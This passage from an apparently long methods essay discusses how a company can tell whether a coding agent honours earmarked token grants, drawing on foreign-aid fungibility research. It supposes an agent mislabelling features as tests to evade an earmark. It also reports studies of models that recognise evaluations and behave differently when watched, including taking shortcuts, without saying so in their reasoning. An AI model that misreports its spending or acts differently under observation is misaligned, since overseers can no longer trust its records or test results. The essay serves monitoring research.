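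Before starting work, the models could inspect the code and estimate how many tokens they would need. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, so the estimates accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models also tended to underestimate, especially for the text they would have to read. Human experts' difficulty ratings weren't a good guide either. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

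Random variation makes a single month's split unreliable, but it averages out over many runs. Systematic underestimation doesn't. If the coding agent underestimated tests and features by the same proportion, it would finish less work but keep the split it planned. Suppose instead that its estimates for tests are right and features take 56% more tokens than it expects. It plans to put 0.40 into tests and works through both lists at the planned pace until the tokens run out. The share that goes to tests is then

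0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 1.56) ≈ 0.30.

An agent that wanted exactly what the manager wants would produce the entire gap.

### Measure the error and subtract it

The company can measure the agent's planning mistakes on tasks with a fixed objective and a known best allocation, such as a poker hand in which Alice can see Bob's cards.

It could take copies of old code, plant faults in them, list some small features, and tell the agent that only its score counts. Suppose an agent that spends x tokens on tests and n on features scores

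40 ln x + 60 ln n.

The best share for tests is then 40/(40 + 60), or 0.40, however many tokens the agent has. Real tasks won't follow this formula exactly, but the company can find the best split by trying many splits and comparing the scores.

The agent should do these calibration tasks with the same tools, instructions and limits as its ordinary work. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, results varied about 1.5 times as much between repeated runs with a spending cap as without one, although part of the increase arose because success rates moved closer to one half.

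On the calibration tasks, the coding agent puts 0.34 into tests, which is 0.06 less than the best share. The company subtracts this error from the gap in ordinary work:

(0.40 − 0.30) − (0.40 − 0.34) = 0.04.

Poor budgeting would therefore account for 0.12 million of the missing 0.2 million tokens, leaving 0.08 million unexplained. If the remainder has a standard error of 0.03 million, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10 million. Since this includes zero, the company hasn't shown that the agent has a separate objective. It hasn't ruled one out either, because at the upper end of the interval a separate objective could account for the whole gap.

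To get a standard error of 0.03 by again comparing single choices between a test and a feature, the company needs about 750 choices from the manager, 750 from the agent at its ordinary work and 750 from the agent on calibration tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a true remainder of 0.04, it would need about 3,300 of each, and the manager would spend 55 hours on hers instead of six.

### What the subtraction assumes

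The company assumes that the agent makes the same mistakes in both settings, but Nabi and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. When they renamed the functions that the agent had to repair, its success rate without a cap fell from 77.2% to 59.8%, even though the faults were the same. An agent may likewise budget well on code that resembles its training data and badly on the company's own code, so the company should calibrate on its own code.

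The consequences of a mistake matter too. With the scoring formula above, putting 0.34 into tests instead of 0.40 loses only 0.8 points, while doubling the tokens would add 69 points. An agent that cared only about its score would gain little by correcting the error. If a missing test does much more harm in ordinary work, the agent may be more careful there, and the company would be subtracting too much.

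The size of the error may also depend on the best share. An agent that always allocates 85% of the best share would fall 0.06 short when that share is 0.40 and 0.09 short when it is 0.60. The company should use calibration tasks with a best share close to the one the manager chose, and add a few with different best shares to see how the error changes.

The agent also has to accept the objective of the calibration tasks. If it favours features there as well, part of the 0.06 comes from the preference the company is looking for, and subtracting it hides evidence of that preference. The company could replace the features with something the agent has no apparent reason to favour, such as tests for a different part of the program. If the agent recognises the tasks as an evaluation, it could budget more carefully than usual. The company would then subtract too little and mistake ordinary carelessness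 for a separate objective.

Finally, the manager may budget badly herself. The company uses her informed choice of 0.40 as its standard for ordinary work, but if she always puts too much into tests, her mistake explains part of the gap between the agent's choice and hers. She should do some of the calibration tasks too.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too. An agent that shares the manager's objective but makes an error of 0.06 on calibration tasks and 0.10 in ordinary work would fit the data perfectly. The company rejects that explanation only because it assumes the agent plans the same way in both settings, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

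### Signs of a different objective

Three further patterns would make a different objective more likely than poor budgeting.

A shortfall that always favours the same end isn't enough to show that the agent has a different objective, because the models tested by Bai and colleagues consistently underestimated their costs without any sign of a rival goal. The company should change the circumstances that could cause a mistake and see whether the shortfall still favours the same end. For instance, it could assign features whose costs are easy to predict, or list the tests first. If the agent neglects whatever comes last, reversing the list should reverse the shortfall, whereas an agent that wants more features should favour them in either order.

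The company could also check whether the shortfall persists when the right allocation is easy. It could tell the agent what each task is likely to cost, keep a running total and offer a ready-made plan that puts 0.40 into tests. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, so the company wouldn't need to rely on the agent's estimates. It also finds that more careful task descriptions can substantially reduce the tokens used on some tasks. If this help closes the gap, poor budgeting was probably the cause. An agent that understands the plan but keeps replacing tests with features is harder to excuse, though it may have noticed something about the code that the manager missed.

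The most informative sign of a different objective is that the agent's spending changes when the value of the rival goal changes. Suppose the company suspects that the agent builds features because its training rewarded finished tasks. In some runs, the software could mark each feature as a finished task, and in others leave features unmarked while still marking tests. The features would be equally useful to the company either way, so the manager's choice should stay at 0.40. If the agent moves tokens from tests to features only when features count as finished, its spending depends on something the manager doesn't value. A planning mistake could still produce this pattern if the agent took the marks as a hint about the company's priorities. The company should therefore tell the agent in both sets of runs that the marks don't matter, and check that it can repeat this back.

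## Check the assumptions about fungibility and observability

According to the company's ledger, the whole grant went to tests. In the experiment, the estimated rise in test spending was 1.1 million tokens, and the well-informed manager would have spent 40% of an unrestricted grant on tests. Each of these results depends on assumptions, and if an assumption is false, more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

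| Verdict | Assumption | If it fails | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced use | Labels match the work | The ledger counts other work as tests | Inspect a random sample of entries |
| Traced use | A fixed rule divides shared costs | The amount depends on who divides them | Recalculate with the most and least generous rules |
| Additional use | The company sees all spending on tests | Displacement seems to occur when it hasn't, or stays hidden | List every account and service that could pay for tests |
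| Additional use, as evidence that the agent heeds the earmark | The agent could have avoided the earmark's effect by moving its own resources | An agent that ignores labels looks obedient | See whether agents with an unrestricted grant spend at least the grant's amount on tests |
| Additional use | Runs don't affect each other | The earmark usually looks weaker than it is | Give each run its own memory and cache |
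| Additional use | The period is long enough | The company misses later changes | Continue for several months |
| Additional use | The agent behaves as it would in ordinary work | The result doesn't apply to real grants | Assign real grants at random |
| Intended use | The manager knows what the agent knows | Missing information looks like a different objective | Show her records that the agent didn't write |
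| Intended use | Only control of the tokens changes | A change in prices or priorities looks like a different objective | Keep the model, prices and total budget the same |
| Intended use | The agent budgets equally well on calibration tasks and ordinary work | Poor budgeting looks like a different objective, or hides one | Calibrate on the company's own code |

The verdict on intended use also needs correct labels and complete records, because the company compares the manager's spending on tests with the agent's.

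### When the agent has no way around the earmark

We can learn about an agent from an earmark only if the agent could have cancelled the earmark's effect. The next table describes an agent that ignores labels. The agent puts 30% of its tokens into tests whenever it can, but software prevents it from charging other work to an earmarked grant. The last column applies the earlier fungibility formula, in which 1 means the earmark had no effect.

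| Own budget (millions) | Grant (millions) | Tests with no grant | Tests with unrestricted grant | Tests with earmarked grant | Fungibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |

The agent is equally indifferent to the label in every row. Its fungibility falls because the grant becomes larger than the amount it would have chosen to spend on tests, so the earmark binds. In the last row, the agent has no other budget, and a perfectly obedient agent would also score 0. To tell the two agents apart, the company could remove the software block in a few supervised runs and see whether the agent still spends the grant on tests.

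The same thing happens with foreign aid. A research brief from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, describes Leiderer's argument that aid for a particular project is less fungible than money paid into a government's general budget only if the recipient depends heavily on aid or had little commitment to the donor's priorities to begin with. In either case, the recipient has little spending of its own to withdraw.

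The earmark rarely forces the coding agent to spend more on tests than it otherwise would. Runs with an unrestricted grant spent an average of 3.6 million tokens on tests, with a standard deviation of 0.8 million. If spending is normally distributed, about 2% of runs would fall below the grant size of 2.0 million, and raising those runs to 2.0 million would increase the average by only about 7,000 tokens. The earmark's effect of 0.5 million tokens must therefore have another cause.

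The agent also has to be free to move its own tokens. If the company's scheduling software reserved 3.0 million of them for tests, there would be no displacement, whatever the agent preferred. And an agent that doesn't know about a grant can't respond to it. This knowledge mattered in an experiment in Malawi described by AidData, a research lab that studies development finance. Researchers asked 460 members of parliament and local councillors to allocate education supplies among schools in their areas, after telling some of the politicians, chosen at random, about foreign aid projects at those schools. Politicians who learned of the aid were 22–29% less likely to give anything to a school that had an aid project.

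The researchers found no sign that the displaced supplies went more often to political supporters or to schools that the politicians' relatives attended. In interviews, politicians mostly cited fairness and need, and several mentioned schools that donors had overlooked. A coding agent that moves tokens away from tests after receiving a grant might also have a good reason.

### GPU time, permissions and money

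Displacement also requires that the granted resource can replace something the agent already uses. Tokens for the same model are fully interchangeable. Money can replace almost anything the agent would otherwise have bought, so a grant in dollars leaves the most room for displacement. Comparing a dollar grant with a token budget also requires a price. At $5 per million tokens, $10 buys 2 million tokens. If the price halves during the month, the same spending buys twice as many tokens, and the company might mistake the increase for a stronger preference for testing.

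GPU time is not fully interchangeable. Unused hours can't be saved for later, and a program that needs a lot of memory won't run on a smaller chip. Suppose the agent has 100 GPU-hours on small chips and receives another 20 on large ones to train a fault-finding model that doesn't fit on the small chips. The agent couldn't have used its own hours for that job, so the grant doesn't free any of them for other work. The earmark would seem to work perfectly, but only because the hardware prevents substitution. The company could test for this by checking whether the agent had ever done the same work on both kinds of chip.

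Tool permissions don't add up the way tokens or hours do. In Su's model of an agent, a task almost always fails if it requires more authority than the agent has, however much computing power is available. Once the agent may read a database, a second permission to read it adds nothing, so "additional use per unit of permission" has no clear meaning. But a permission can free other resources. If access to realistic sample data saves the agent 200,000 tokens it used to spend inventing test data, it can spend those tokens on building features. The company should therefore compare the agent's token spending with and without the permission, and separately check whether the agent used the permission for anything else.

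Su also notes that a budget the agent can't spend has no effect on the agent's behavior. If the coding agent had already reached its provider's limit on requests, 2.0 million more tokens would change nothing. The company could then mistake a technical limit for the agent's indifference to the purpose.

### Spending outside the ledger

To calculate additional use, the company has to see everything that anyone spends on the agent's tests. Research on foreign aid shows that a comparison can be badly wrong when the grant records and spending records cover different things.

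Some aid never passes through the recipient government's budget, for example when a donor hires a foreign health consultant and pays the salary directly. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, points out that researchers often compared all the aid donors reported with the spending governments recorded. The consultant's salary then counts as health aid but not as government health spending, so the government appears to have withdrawn money from health even if it didn't.

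Suppose aid on the budget raises recorded spending by *a* dollars per dollar, and aid off the budget raises it by *b*. If the two kinds of aid vary independently, a researcher who lumps them together estimates

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

where *w* is the share of the variation in total aid that comes from on-budget aid. When there is no displacement, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, because off-budget aid should leave the government's own spending unchanged. The combined estimate is then just *w*. With *w* = 0.3, it would look as though governments had moved 70 cents of each dollar elsewhere. Using only the aid that governments report doesn't solve the problem either. It leaves out off-budget aid, which may itself affect government spending and tends to vary with the aid that is on the budget.

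Van de Sijpe examined education and health spending in 108 countries from 1990 to 2003. He used aid for whole-sector programmes to represent on-budget aid, and technical cooperation, such as training and expert advice, to represent off-budget aid. The table shows how much recorded government spending rose per dollar of each kind of aid, estimated from changes within countries.

| Aid | Education | Health |
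|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | $0.00 | $0.26 |
| Sector programmes (no displacement would give $1) | $1.21 | $0.84 |
| Technical cooperation (no displacement would give $0) | −$0.01 | $0.01 |

When technical cooperation is combined with other aid, education aid appears completely fungible and health aid mostly so. Van de Sijpe separated the two and found little sign of displacement. The combined figure for education was so misleading because technical cooperation made up more than 70% of education aid.

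The corrected estimates also have weaknesses. For technical cooperation in health, the margin of error includes displacement of about 60 cents per dollar. Sector programmes were a small part of aid, so a few countries strongly affect the results. Leaving out Lesotho lowers the education estimate from $1.21 to $0.82, and leaving out Tonga raises it to $1.51. The working-paper version, *Is foreign aid fungible?*, warns that the programme estimates also become imprecise and unstable in models that allow for gradual adjustment. The team that estimated health-aid displacement in the Lancet accepts that researchers should separate the two kinds of aid, but maintains that its data captured on-budget aid well enough.

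The company could make the same mistake. Suppose it granted 1.2 million tokens plus a testing service that did work worth 0.8 million, and paid for the service from another account. If the agent withdrew none of its own tokens from testing, the ledger would show test spending rising from 3.0 to 4.2 million. A manager who expected 5.0 million would wrongly accuse the agent of displacing 0.8 million, because only the 1.2 million granted as tokens should appear in that ledger.

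Missing records can also hide displacement. If the agent had been getting 0.3 million tokens' worth of tests from a free outside service and stopped when the grant arrived, total testing would have risen by 0.8 million tokens, but the ledger would still show a rise of 1.1 million. Helper agents can create the same gap. For example, Hua and colleagues' recording system doesn't cover work that an agent passes to another agent that lacks the recording software. Before the experiment, the company should list every account, free allowance and helper that could contribute to tests, and either record its use or block it in all groups.

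### Other work labelled as tests

The ledger may include all the spending but mislabel some of it. Suppose 0.5 million of the 1.1 million rise in test spending went to other work that the agent had labelled as tests. The earmark gives the agent a reason to do this that an unrestricted grant wouldn't, because the agent isn't allowed to spend the earmarked grant on features.

The true rise is then 0.6 million tokens, the same as with an unrestricted grant. Test spending rose by 0.30 per earmarked token instead of 0.55, so fungibility is

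1 − (0.30 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 1,

not 0.64. The earmark changed the labels and nothing else.

The company doesn't know how much work the agent mislabelled. If *r* is that amount in millions of tokens, and the other groups' labels are correct, fungibility is about 0.64 + *r*/1.4. If the company knows only that *r* is between 0 and 0.5, it should report fungibility as a range from 0.64 to 1. Additional use is then between 0.6 and 1.1 million tokens. Traced use is between 1.5 and 2.0 million, depending on how much of the mislabelled work the agent charged to the grant.

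Economists call such limits bounds. They include every value that fits the data and the company's assumptions. Adding runs doesn't narrow them as it would a confidence interval, because the labels on each new run are just as doubtful. The experiment also has sampling error. If the labels are correct, the 95% confidence interval for fungibility is 0.43 to 0.86. Mislabelling could shift that interval upwards by as much as 0.36, so the range that allows for both problems is 0.43 to about 1.2.

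Better records can narrow the bounds. Suppose a reviewer checks the work behind 60 randomly chosen tokens from the earmarked group's test entries and finds that all of it was testing. The company can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 4.1 million tokens, or 0.2 million per run, were mislabelled. The upper bound on fungibility falls from 1 to 0.79. The reviewer should inspect the other groups too. If every group had the same amount of mislabelled work, the errors would cancel out and fungibility would still be 0.64. If only the group with the unrestricted grant had any mislabelled work, the true value would be below 0.64.

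### One piece of work, two purposes

Some work has no single correct label, such as reading the payment code for both a test and a feature. Suppose the agent used 30,000 tokens to read the code, 8,000 to write the test and 12,000 to build the feature. The company could calculate the test's token use in at least four ways.

| Rule | Tokens charged to the test |
|---|---|
| Only what the test added | 8,000 |
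| Reading divided in proportion to the other costs | 20,000 |
| Reading divided equally | 23,000 |
| Everything the test would have needed on its own | 38,000 |

The middle two rules suit a ledger because the amounts they assign to the test and the feature add up to the 50,000 tokens the agent used. Applying the first rule to both would leave out the tokens used for reading, and the last rule would count them twice. But the first rule is better for measuring how much the test added to the total. If the agent would have built the feature anyway, the test added only 8,000 tokens.

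How the company divides shared reading between tests and features matters more if the earmark leads the agent to combine the two. Suppose each month-long run with an earmarked grant includes 0.4 million tokens of shared reading, runs in other groups include none, and the company counts half of the reading as test spending, which brings test spending to 4.1 million tokens. Counting none of the reading would give 3.9 million and a fungibility of 0.79, while counting all of it would give 4.3 million and a fungibility of 0.50. The company should apply the same rule to every group and report the results of counting none and all of the reading. It can also compare how many planted faults each group's tests find, which doesn't require dividing the tokens.

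### Runs that affect each other, and results that change over time

The experiment assumes that a grant to one run doesn't affect the others. Giving each run its own copy of the code doesn't ensure this if the agents share a memory. An agent with the earmarked grant might save a note that the company wants more tests this month. If agents with the unrestricted grant read the note, they may write more tests too.

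Suppose the agents in 40% of the runs with an unrestricted grant read such notes and behave as though their grant were earmarked. Average test spending across all the unrestricted runs rises from 3.6 to 3.8 million tokens. The label effect then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 million tokens and fungibility rises from 0.64 to 0.75, even though the agents that received the earmark behave as before.

Runs that share a cache can affect each other's costs. Model providers often store recently processed text and charge less when an agent sends it again. If one run has already loaded the test files, the next can read them for less. A ledger in dollars would then show lower test spending for whichever group ran later. Runs that share a request limit can also slow each other down, because a busy group leaves less capacity for the others.

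The safest solution is to give each run its own memory, cache and request limit. If that isn't possible, the company can assign the same kind of grant to every run that shares a memory. That design requires more runs because runs that share notes tend to behave alike. With clusters of five runs and a correlation of 0.3 between runs in the same cluster, each group would need 2.2 times as many runs (1 + 4 × 0.3), which raises the earlier figure of 41 to about 90.

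Even with fully separate runs, one month may be unrepresentative. Gordon's school districts seemed to spend their whole grants on schools at first but offset them within three years. *The impact of aid on total government expenditures*, which studies a panel of countries, finds the opposite pattern, with aid highly fungible in the short run but only partly so in the long run. The company therefore can't assume that a one-month estimate is too low or too high.

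An agent's behaviour may also drift without any change in the grant. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to its successor, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. The company should run all the groups over the same weeks, so that any drift affects them equally, and check whether the difference between them lasts.

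### Agents that suspect a test

An agent might also respect the earmark because it thinks the company is testing it. Newer models are better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the figures don't show how often a model considers the question during its work.

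Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being watched or tested. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten models followed a rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

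The effect can also differ between versions of the same model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to take a shortcut. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the result gives the company a reason to repeat its experiment after a model upgrade.

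Models sometimes behave worse in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Hsu and Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real coding work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A coding agent that thought the company was testing its thrift might likewise leave much of the grant unspent.

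The company can't rule this out by searching the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six openly available models wrote with internal signals that distinguished tests from real use. The two were only weakly correlated (below 0.19), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

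A better approach is to avoid artificial tasks. Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of another copy's work. It identified 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, but mislabeled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. When the team had a model regenerate the next reply in real conversations, the results were much closer to those for real use than to those for traditional tests. Tools are harder to imitate, but the team used the original records, the right version of the code and other aids to simulate coding sessions that another model could hardly tell from real ones.

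The company can also assign real grants at random to agents doing their ordinary work. With 41 agent-months in each of the three groups, 20 coding agents would finish the experiment in a little over six months. The agents would have no invented project to recognise, and anything about the workplace that made them suspicious would probably do so in every group. If suspicion raised test spending equally across the groups, the increase would cancel out when the company compared the groups.

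The suspicion wouldn't cancel out if it changed how agents treat an earmark. Suppose half the agents with the earmarked grant suspect they are being evaluated and spend 4.6 million tokens on tests, while the rest spend 3.6 million, as they would with an unrestricted grant. The average is 4.1 million, so the label effect is 0.5 million. If only 5% of agents became suspicious once such grants were routine, the effect would fall to 0.05 million. Random assignment can't prevent this distortion if the earmark message arouses suspicion. The company could make the message look like its usual budget notices and continue the experiment until earmarks are no longer new.

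Observing ordinary work is also unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If none of the 41 runs with an earmarked grant contained diversion, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. In a more extreme example from Williams and colleagues, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Finally, the agents may behave well in ordinary work because they know the company keeps a ledger. The company could tell some of them that nobody will check their spending, as in the experiment Fadelli describes, but it would have to keep checking to learn anything, and the agents might not believe what they were told.
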